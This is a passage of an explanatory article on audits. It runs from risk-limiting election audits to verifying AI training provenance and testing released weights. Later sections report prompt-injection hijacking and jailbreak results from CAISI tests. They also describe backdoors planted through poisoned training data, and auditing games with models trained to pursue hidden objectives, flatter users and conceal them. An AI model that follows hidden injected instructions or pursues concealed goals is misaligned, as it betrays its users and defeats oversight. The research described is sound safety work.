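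Officials begin with a ballot manifest, a list of where the ballots are. It might list 913 boxes, with 301 ballots in box 1, 199 in box 2, and so on. They have to compile it without relying on the voting system, because common mistakes include scanning a box twice or forgetting one. Karov and Naor (2023) explain in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* that if nobody knows how many ballots a batch contains, a single batch that the auditors never open could hold enough votes to change the winner.

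Next, officials publish the reported result before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine. Otherwise, a dishonest official could wait until the ballots were chosen and then alter only the tallies the auditors wouldn't check.

The draw takes place in public. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) reports that officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice twenty times. The officials enter the digits into a published formula that produces a long series of random-looking numbers, each identifying a ballot on the manifest. Nobody can predict the selection before the dice are rolled, but afterwards anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the auditors pulled the right ballots.

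People then retrieve the selected ballots and read the voters' marks directly from the paper. They must not use barcodes or scanned images, which software could have altered. Appel and Stark compare relying on such records to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty". In a comparison audit, the auditors check each ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. In a ballot-polling audit, they note only which candidate each ballot supports. This resembles an exit poll, but without the errors caused by voters who lie or decline to answer.

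After each ballot or group of ballots, the auditors calculate how strong the evidence is. They stop once it meets the risk limit. Otherwise, they draw more ballots, continuing if necessary until they have counted all of them. If the full hand count disagrees with the machine's result, the hand count replaces it. This correction is possible only if the audit finishes before the result becomes final or the law lets officials revise a certified result.

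### How many ballots the auditors need

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes the best-known ballot-polling method. It uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, which compares two possibilities as the data arrive. If the machines report that one candidate beat another by 55 percent to 45 percent, the auditors compare this with a tie, the wrong result hardest to tell from a true win. Auditors could also apply Wald's test to the decisions of an AI system.

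The evidence starts at 1. If the reported result is right, a randomly drawn ballot has a 55 percent chance of being for the winner. In a tie, it has a 50 percent chance. A ballot for the winner is therefore 55/50, or 1.1, times as likely under the reported result as in a tie, so the auditors multiply the evidence by 1.1. For a ballot for the loser, they multiply it by 45/50, or 0.9. A blank ballot changes nothing. *RAIRE* (2019), a paper on auditing ranked-choice elections, states that the audit can stop when the evidence passes 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent.

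If the sample matches the report exactly, the evidence is about 1.65 after 100 ballots, 4.5 after 300 and 12 after 500. It passes 20 at 600 ballots, with 330 for the winner and 270 for the loser:

1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

An actual audit may finish much sooner or much later, depending on which ballots are drawn. It could end after only 32 ballots if all of them were for the winner.

The evidence in the audit behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the money by 1.1 or 0.9, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is then at most one in twenty, because a higher chance would let the gambler profit on average by stopping there. If the reported winner lost, the gambler's odds are even worse. Since the auditors confirm the winner only when the total reaches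 twenty dollars, the chance of confirming a wrong winner is at most 5 percent, however often they check the total. With an ordinary statistical test, each additional check would raise the chance of a wrong result.

Ottoboni and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the average number of ballots when the reported result is accurate, where *m* is the winner's lead as a share of the vote:

average sample ≈ 2 ln(1/risk limit) / *m*²

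At 55 to 45, the lead is 0.10 and the formula gives about 600 ballots. At 51 to 49, the lead is 0.02 and the formula gives about 15,000, so a lead one-fifth the size requires 25 times as many ballots. In the closer race, each ballot multiplies the evidence by only 1.02 or 0.98, and nearly as many ballots in the sample lower it as raise it. A different test would not help much. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) reports that, if the sample size has no cap, no other test with the same risk limit needs fewer ballots on average to tell these two possibilities apart.

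The formula doesn't include the number of voters. If 55 percent of the ballots are for the winner, each draw has a 55 percent chance of picking one of them, whether there are a hundred thousand ballots or ten million. Ottoboni and colleagues simulated how large a first sample officials should draw if they want a 90 percent chance of not having to draw a second. That sample has to be larger than the average audit needs, because some audits run long.

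| Ballots cast | Sample at 55 to 45 | Sample at 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% (about 2,000) | 30% (about 30,000) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4% (about 40,000) |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02% (about 2,000) | 0.42% (about 42,000) |

The size of the contest matters only when the sample is a large share of the ballots, as in the top right corner of the table. A close race in a small town may require nearly a full hand count, but there are few ballots to count. State races usually have margins wide enough for a small sample. Lindeman and colleagues found that the median of 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 would have needed a sample of about 307 ballots. Appel and Stark estimate that finding a ballot and writing down the votes in two or three contests takes two minutes, so 600 ballots would take about twenty hours.

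Comparison audits need even fewer ballots. With one such method, the number of ballots needed for a 5 percent risk limit is about 7 divided by the margin, if the auditors find no errors. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the margin for the second and last place in the general election was 8.76 percent of the ballots cast. A comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots from the entire state, and ballot polling about 443. At a margin of 2 percent, a comparison audit needs about 350 ballots and ballot polling about 15,000. Comparison audits need fewer because the auditors learn directly how often the machine misread a ballot. But the voting system has to keep a separate record for each ballot that officials can match to the paper, and in 2020 most systems could not do this.

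Ballot polling can also cause unnecessary work. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of an election with 50,000 ballots in which the machines report a 70 to 30 split but the true split is 60 to 40. The reported winner is correct, but the test is based on the reported 70 percent share. When only about 60 percent of the sampled ballots are for the winner, the evidence tends not to grow, and the audit would very probably end in a full hand count that confirms the same winner.

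### Whether voters check machine-printed ballots

These calculations depend on the paper showing what voters chose. That is a fairly safe assumption for hand-marked ballots, since the voter made the mark. But many polling places use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a completed ballot for the voter to take to a scanner. Malicious software could show the right choices on the screen and print different ones, and an audit of the printouts would then confirm the wrong winner.

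Rivest and Wack had classified these machines as strongly software-independent because voters could read the printout before casting it. In 2008 Rivest explicitly stated the assumption that enough voters would notice an error, and added that some voter education might be necessary if they did not.

Studies since then suggest that voters rarely catch errors on the printout. When Richard DeMillo and others watched voters use the machines in Tennessee in 2018, 47 percent did not look at the printout at all, and the rest looked at their 18-contest ballots for an average of 3.9 seconds, according to Appel and Stark. In a mock election that Matthew Bernhard and others ran with real voters, the machines changed one vote on every ballot, and only 7 percent of the voters noticed.

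Appel and Stark consider a hacked machine that changes 5 percent of the votes in a contest where 7 percent of voters check their ballots carefully. Changes to 4.65 percent of the votes go unnoticed, enough to decide a moderately close race. About one voter in 285 notices a change and complains, but can't prove what they touched on the screen. Officials can't tell a hacked machine from a forgetful or dishonest voter, so few would cancel an election over these complaints.

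They conclude that software independence is too weak a standard, because detecting an error does not help if the voter cannot convince anyone else of it. With Richard DeMillo, they proposed two further requirements. A system is contestable if it produces public evidence of a problem whenever software has changed the outcome. It is defensible if officials can prove a correct outcome to the public despite any software faults. In their view, hand-marked ballots meet both requirements if officials keep them safe, and machine-marked ballots meet neither.

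Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, defends the machines in *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019). He points out that many people cannot mark a paper ballot by hand because of poor eyesight, limited movement or difficulty reading. The machines also offer many languages, prevent people from voting for too many candidates and can warn them about skipped contests. In earlier experiments at Rice, between a third and a half of participants noticed when a machine changed their choices on its summary screen. Wallach considers the Tennessee figures unreliable because they did not come from a controlled study.

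His remedy is to test the machines during the election. Auditors visit polling places unannounced, make random choices on a machine and compare the printout with what they entered. If the software changes 1 percent of ballots, 468 such tests have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one change. As with ballot polling, the number of tests does not depend on the size of the electorate. Election offices can also watch for polling places where unusually many voters ask for a fresh ballot.

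Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran another experiment at Rice, reported in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, to distinguish voters who could not find errors from those who never looked. They had 108 people vote on a machine that printed some of their choices wrongly. Most did not examine the printout, but 76 percent of those who did noticed that something was wrong. This suggests that reminders from poll workers could help. The result may be somewhat optimistic, though, because participants voted from a prepared list and so knew what the printout should contain. In some versions, the machine also changed 40 percent of the choices, which is more than a careful attacker would risk.

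Both sides accept that many voters don't check, but they disagree about whether better procedures can make up for it. Appel and Stark have the stronger case. Wallach's calculation works only if the software behaves the same way for auditors and voters, and he describes how malicious code could stay inactive until it receives a "secret knock", an odd input that no tester would try. That attack is risky because it requires accomplices, but software might also change only the ballots of voters whom auditors rarely imitate, such as those who use the audio ballot. More importantly, a test that detects a cheating machine cannot restore the votes it has already changed. Officials would know that something was wrong but have no reliable ballots to count, which is weak software independence at best. Wallach's points about accessibility remain valid, and they support keeping the machines for voters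 who need them and letting everyone else use a pen.

### How common these audits are

The United States has no national auditing standard, as the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes. According to the MIT Election Lab, every state and Washington, D.C., checks its vote counts in some way. As of August 2026, 36 states required a traditional audit, and seven required a risk-limiting one. In 2020, Appel and Stark listed four states that required risk-limiting audits: Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia. Colorado began its statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017 and was the first state to make them routine.

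Other counts differ because they use different definitions. The Movement Advancement Project (2026), a think tank, found that 16 states conducted risk-limiting audits in February 2026, including states where the audits were optional or still a pilot program. In the Election Assistance Commission's (2026) corrected results from its 2024 survey, 24 percent of states reported requiring a risk-limiting audit, and 68.4 percent reported requiring a traditional audit by hand. More states may follow. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Implementing the Recommendations of the Risk-Limiting Audits Working Group* (2026) describes a bill that would introduce the audits for state elections, with a risk limit of no more than 5 percent.

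An audit called risk-limiting may not meet the requirements for one. In a report for Free Speech For People, an advocacy group, Greenhalgh and Jefferson examined audits of the 2024 election in the seven presidential swing states. Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania all said they conducted risk-limiting audits, but Greenhalgh and Jefferson judged that none of the three met the requirements. Pennsylvania audited only the race for state treasurer, not the presidential race. Michigan audited its ballots months after certifying the result, too late for the audit to correct it. Arizona and North Carolina did better, though Greenhalgh and Jefferson recommended improvements there too. They did not suggest that any of the seven results was wrong.

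Georgia put the most work into counting paper of doubtful value. Its 2022 audit tallied more than 231,000 ballot cards by hand, while a newer method would have needed about 1,300, according to Stark (2023). Everyone who votes in person in Georgia must use a ballot-marking device, so most of the effort went into checking that the scanners had correctly read what other computers had printed.

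## Whether published weights can be traced to published data and code

Anyone can test a claim that an ordinary program came from particular source code by compiling that code again. The same compiler, run on the same source code with the same settings, should produce an identical program file. GAO relied on this when it watched ES&S rebuild the iVotronic's firmware. Many open-source projects now arrange their code so that any user can run this test, a practice called reproducible builds.

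Identical files prove less if someone has tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to do this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. He then made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both tricks into every new copy of itself, which let him delete them from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the login program with this compiler would get an identical file that also contained the secret password. GAO's rebuild had the same weakness, because ES&S supplied the tools. Testers can reduce the risk by using an unrelated second compiler, since an attacker would then have to corrupt both.

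### Why training rarely gives the same weights twice

For an AI model, the equivalent test is to run the published training code on the published data and compare the new weights with the published ones. Few organizations could afford this for a large model. Those that could would almost certainly get different weights, even if the developer had been honest.

The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. BF16, a number format widely used in training, has only eight binary digits of precision, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a computer has to add 256, 1 and 1 in this format:

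(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

In the first case, 257 lies halfway between two numbers that BF16 can store, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 257 again, which is rounded to 256 again. Training software usually keeps more digits during addition, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

A training run involves an enormous number of sums, many with thousands of terms. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, split each sum into parts, add the parts at the same time and then combine the results. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs, and the order in which they combine the results can depend on which part finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference carries over and may grow.

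In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much two training runs can differ when nobody cheats. They trained an 8-billion-weight model once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. Training error differed between the runs from the first step onward, typically by about 1 percent and at most by 20 percent. Both runs used 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper than BF16 does but more sensitive to rounding.

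If an auditor retrains the model from the published data and code and gets slightly different weights, they can't tell whether rounding caused the difference or the developer added some undeclared documents. Accepting a close match would still let the auditor detect an entirely different dataset, but it would not rule out a backdoor, which may take only a few poisoned documents.

### What users still have to take on trust

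Zingg and colleagues conclude from this that people who use a fully open model must still trust its developer to a significant degree. They compare such models with closed ones and with open-source software:

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must take on trust | The whole process, including that the service runs the advertised model | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | In principle little; in practice, the build tools, outside components and quality of review |
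| What users can check | The model's answers and benchmark scores | Also the data, code and weights; they can retrain part of the model for an approximate check | The source code, and whether a rebuilt program matches the published one |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Avoid obviously bad answers and pass any required evaluations | Also hide the manipulation from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make malicious code look harmless, or hide it in the build tools |

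Openness does restrict a dishonest developer, as the middle column shows. Some people argue that publication keeps developers honest even if few outsiders check, because nobody wants to risk exposure. Zingg and colleagues reply that this depends on the chance of getting caught. A model developer who publishes the wrong training data is much less likely to be caught than a programmer who publishes a program that doesn't match its source code, since anyone can rebuild the program.

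Official audits have the same gap. A government inspector might thoroughly examine and approve a developer's data and code without being able to show that the developer used them to make the model. Zingg and colleagues warn that official approval would then inspire more trust than the evidence supports. They acknowledge that exact checking has worked for a model with about a billion weights, but say it is not yet efficient enough for leading models.

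### A training run that outsiders can repeat

That smaller model is Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-1B* that it has 1.6 billion weights and that they trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, using one batch of text.

Standard training software often has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. Gensyn wanted the same result on different kinds of machines, so that someone with a home computer could check work done on 48 data-center GPUs. It wrote RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that performs every sum in one fixed order on every chip.

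RepOps also removes smaller differences between chips. Some round once when calculating *a* × *b* + *c*, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and RepOps makes other chips do the same. Manufacturers' random number generators produce different sequences from the same starting value, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the starting value and the number's position in the sequence.

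The training text also needed a fixed order, because ordinary software may distribute it differently if the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn arranged all the text into a single sequence before dividing it among the GPUs. The GPUs also have to combine their results after every step. In the usual method, the order of addition depends on the network, so Gensyn replaced it with one that always adds in the same order.

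During the run, the software calculated a hash of the data, weights and other working values at every step. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of those values change. Gensyn published the hashes, the training data and code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To audit a step, a volunteer starts from the state just before it. The audit program does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, adds their results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the new hash with the published one. The two must match exactly, so an extra document can't be hidden within a margin of error.

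This made training much slower. On the same machines, ordinary software processed text 5.2 times as fast, or about 6.7 times as fast when counting the hashing, which took about six seconds per step. Partly because of the expense, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for its similarly sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averages 50.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for Ai2's model.

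Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary", although anyone can run it as part of the audit program. Thompson's problem applies here too, because a hidden flaw in RepOps would affect both the original run and the audit, and the hashes would still match. An independent group could address this by writing its own software that follows the same rounding rules and checking that it produces the same hashes.

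Repeating training exactly is already starting to take less computation. Rhyner and colleagues add numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. The extra computation is limited because sums of products of 4-bit numbers usually fit in the space the chip provides. Their software checks whether each sum fits and, if it doesn't, recalculates it exactly. In 200-step runs, their 8-billion-weight model came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips and on one or four GPUs. For larger inputs, the method added 12 to 61 percent to training time on AMD chips. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a complete training run, which has many thousands of steps.

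### How many steps auditors would have to check

Someone has to replay a training step before its hash proves anything about it. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single GPU of the kind used in the run would need about 15 minutes to replay each step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore proposes that many volunteers each check some steps until together they have covered them all.

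If they cover only part of it, the chance of catching a fraud depends on how many steps the developer altered. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the formula for auditors who choose *s* of *N* steps at random when *k* of them are false:

chance of detection = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one false step, the formula reduces to *s*/*N*, the share of steps checked. If 1 percent of the steps are false, each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, this gives:

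| False steps | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 76,900 |
| 10 | About 21,000 |
| 100 | About 2,400 |
| 810 (1 percent) | About 300 |

The top row is the most worrying because a developer may need to alter only one step. A typical step in Open-1B's training took in about 3,500 documents, so a single step could include many poisoned ones. The developer could also overwrite the weights once and then continue honestly. As Xia and colleagues point out, later steps can be correct even though they start from corrupted weights. Ballot audits can use small samples because it takes many altered ballots to change the winner, unless the race is very close. A small sample of training steps could miss the only one that was altered.

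To replay a step, an auditor may also have to replay the steps before it. Gensyn published a checkpoint only every 100 steps, and an auditor can't start between checkpoints because a hash doesn't contain the weights. Checking one step chosen at random would take about 50 steps of replay on average, so 300 separate checks would take about 15,000 steps, nearly a fifth of the run. Replaying the extra steps checks them too, which helps if the false steps are scattered but adds little if they are clustered.

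Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by concentrating checks on steps that looked unusual in the developer's own records. They tested this on 200-step runs that fine-tuned (further trained) a 7-billion-weight model. The steps their method ranked as most unusual included 9 of the 15 in which they had changed how strongly the weights respond to the data, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. A dishonest developer could also make the records look smooth. Random checks are therefore still necessary, and the developer has to commit to its records before anyone draws the sample, just as election officials publish their tallies before rolling the dice.

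### Proofs and trusted hardware

Other methods need less replaying or none, but each requires trust in something else. In the oldest, proof-of-learning (2021), the developer saves checkpoints during training, and an auditor replays some of the stretches between them and accepts small differences. This adds little overhead because it works with ordinary training software. But a developer could hide a small manipulation within the permitted differences, and Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to provide sufficient guarantees.

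Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional exact replay with a quick fingerprint of the weights after every update. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19 percent longer. A signing program on the developer's computers records the fingerprints, and the fast version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter this program. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering harder, but the developer controls the computers and has plenty of time to study it.

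A zero-knowledge proof replaces this kind of trust with a mathematical check. The developer translates the training calculation into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing the numbers. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

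Full training is much harder to prove. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an earlier estimate that proofs would increase the cost of training by a factor of about 500,000. They also point out that existing systems prove a simplified calculation that leaves out the rounding on real GPUs. Their design would prove randomly chosen parts of the actual calculation and add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's training costs. They have not built it and list thirteen open problems, but they expect a working demonstration in about three years.

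*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier proof that avoids the heavy computation. The developer first commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the weights achieve. This can support a claim about how a secret model behaves, but it doesn't prove where the weights came from. It adds little for a fully open model, since anyone can download the weights and run the test.

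Attested hardware relies on the chip maker. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the training program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program adds hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced, and anyone can compare this signed report with the published files.

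Early versions protected only the main processor, which is too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations and the protected processor recalculates a random sample of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that newer Nvidia GPUs can join the protected area and supply a signed report of their own. But according to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have so far shown attested training only for small models and fine-tuning.

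FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that such systems usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular problem for provenance because the developer under suspicion often keeps the machines in its own building.

| Method | What one has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The replay software, and that auditors cover enough steps | Roughly 5 to 7 times ordinary training for Open-1B; 12 to 61 percent extra time with CertiSum |
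| Proof-of-learning | That no harmful change fits within the permitted differences | Low: saved checkpoints and some replay |
| Training Witnesses | That the developer cannot forge or alter the signing program | Up to 19 percent extra time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and a correct translation of training into equations | About 1,000 times the calculation for one fine-tuning step |
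| Attested hardware | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its resistance to attack | Fast for small jobs, but not yet practical for the largest models |

Exact replay is the best of these methods for a fully open model, because the developer has already published everything that a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret, and skeptics can repeat the calculation on their own machines without trusting a chip maker's signature. Attested hardware is more useful to a developer that won't publish its data, although outsiders then learn only that the weights came from data with a certain hash.

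### What a proven origin leaves open

Open-1B's training data contains about 332 million documents from four public collections. General web pages make up two-thirds of it by length. Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering done by the makers of those collections, and someone could have posted a poisoned page that ended up in one of the collections. If so, auditors could replay all 80,957 steps and find that every hash matched, because the poisoned page would be part of the declared data. Xia and colleagues state that ReplayAudit can't detect harmful data that has been declared.

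An auditor would know which documents shaped the model, but not what it had learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit, which they accept "does not eliminate biases", lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. Other AI models also write some training text, and a model trained on that text can pick up their traits. If the earlier model is closed, the auditor cannot trace those traits any further back.

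A proven origin does make later investigations easier. If someone discovers a backdoor in Open-1B, and auditors have replayed the whole run, investigators will know that the cause lies in the published data or code and can search both. Zingg and colleagues note, however, that finding a poisoned document would not prove who planted it. Similarly, the developer of the bank's loan model could prove that it had removed every address from its 400,000 files, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it still infers an applicant's neighborhood from, say, the branch where they applied.

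## What outsiders can learn by examining and testing released weights

If the developer of the bank's loan model publishes its weights, outsiders can test whether the model still infers an applicant's neighborhood. They might write a thousand applications, make a copy of each that differs only in the branch where the person applied, and count how often the recommendation changes. They could run the same test through a paid interface to a model kept on the company's own computers, but weights allow several things that an interface usually does not.

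### What weights allow

A company that sells access to its model can see every question testers ask. It could recognize the testers, limit how much they ask, or close their accounts. Its filters may also hide what the model would have written. People who run the weights themselves can test in private, without those filters, as much as their hardware allows.

Outsiders can also repeat a test on the same weights years later, because a downloaded file doesn't change, whereas a company may update the model behind an interface without notice. The answers may still vary a little, because different chips round numbers differently and most models choose their words partly at random.

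Weights let researchers observe a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine its next word. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognize a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany false answers. They can also use a method called steering, in which they alter the activations while the model is running and see how its answers change. Having the weights also lets them train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use.

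Hardware is the main obstacle to examining and testing released weights. Running even one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 requires the combined memory of several expensive data-center GPUs.

### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Some of the most detailed public tests of released weights come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines instead of using the company's interface, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

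Some tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

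Outside tests can also correct a developer's figures. DeepSeek's results for its V4 Pro model suggested it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used tasks that were not public, so DeepSeek was very unlikely to have trained on the answers to those. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

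Because the tasks are private, other people can't rerun the tests and have to trust CAISI, which is not a neutral party. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and design a different test, which they couldn't do if DeepSeek had kept them private.

Findings can depend heavily on how testers question a model. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

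In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a subtler problem, also by running published weights. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and sometimes added an irrelevant detail about the customer. Without any politically sensitive detail, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27 percent did. CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone had planted this behavior, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow official positions. Because the model wrote flawed programs in both cases, the testers could detect the difference only by comparing large numbers of them.

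By July 2026 the results for Chinese models were more mixed. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit security flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that companies' hosted versions may give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

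Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available. The model's hosting limited which tests they could run. As their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in one of ten attempts.

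### Searching for planted behavior

In most of these tests, the testers knew what they were looking for. Finding hidden behavior is harder because testers don't know what to ask. Researchers measure how well testers can find it through auditing games, in which one team trains a model to behave in a secret way and another team tries to discover that behavior.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access matters, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the test.

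AI agents can play as often as necessary. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of runs. It often fixed on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. The internal tools and the data search mattered most to the agent's success. Someone with only the weights could use the internal tools but could not search the training data, so this result suggests that fully open models are easier to audit.

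AuditBench covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flattered every user, for example, and others quietly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

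| Tools the agent had | Access this requires | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | A paid interface | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | Control of the raw text the model receives | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | Control of the raw text the model receives | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | Control of how the model's answer begins | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

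In text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. These methods helped only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts automatically. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

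Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as "black-box" because none of them uses the model's internal workings. But many commercial interfaces accept only ordinary chat messages, while people who run the weights control all the text the model receives. For these testers, the freedom to prompt the model in unusual ways may be the most useful thing about having the weights.

On average, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Steering toward honesty did particularly badly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

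One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. But with automated user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. A tester is unlikely to guess such a condition, but training had left traces of it in the model.

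Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked in *Pando* whether tools that examine a model's internals reveal anything that the model's own explanations do not. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it. An AI auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and tried to predict others.

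When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, tools that measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known tools gave no reliable benefit, mostly because they showed which facts appeared in the question instead of which ones affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues also proved an upper limit for an ideal auditor:

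gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the amount of information the tool provides about the model's decisions beyond what the model's answers and explanations contain. If the tool provides nothing new, *I* is zero and the tool can't help, however closely it examines the model.

Other studies also found that the value of internal access depends on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in medical decisions. Three internal tools all helped an auditor find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the auditor less likely to find age bias.

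Outsiders may be able to check simple models from their answers alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability. They made 24 copies with planted flaws, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Also giving it the weights of two models without planted flaws barely improved its description of how they worked. But these models had only 25 inputs, and none of the flaws depended on a secret trigger.

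### Models that hide what they can do

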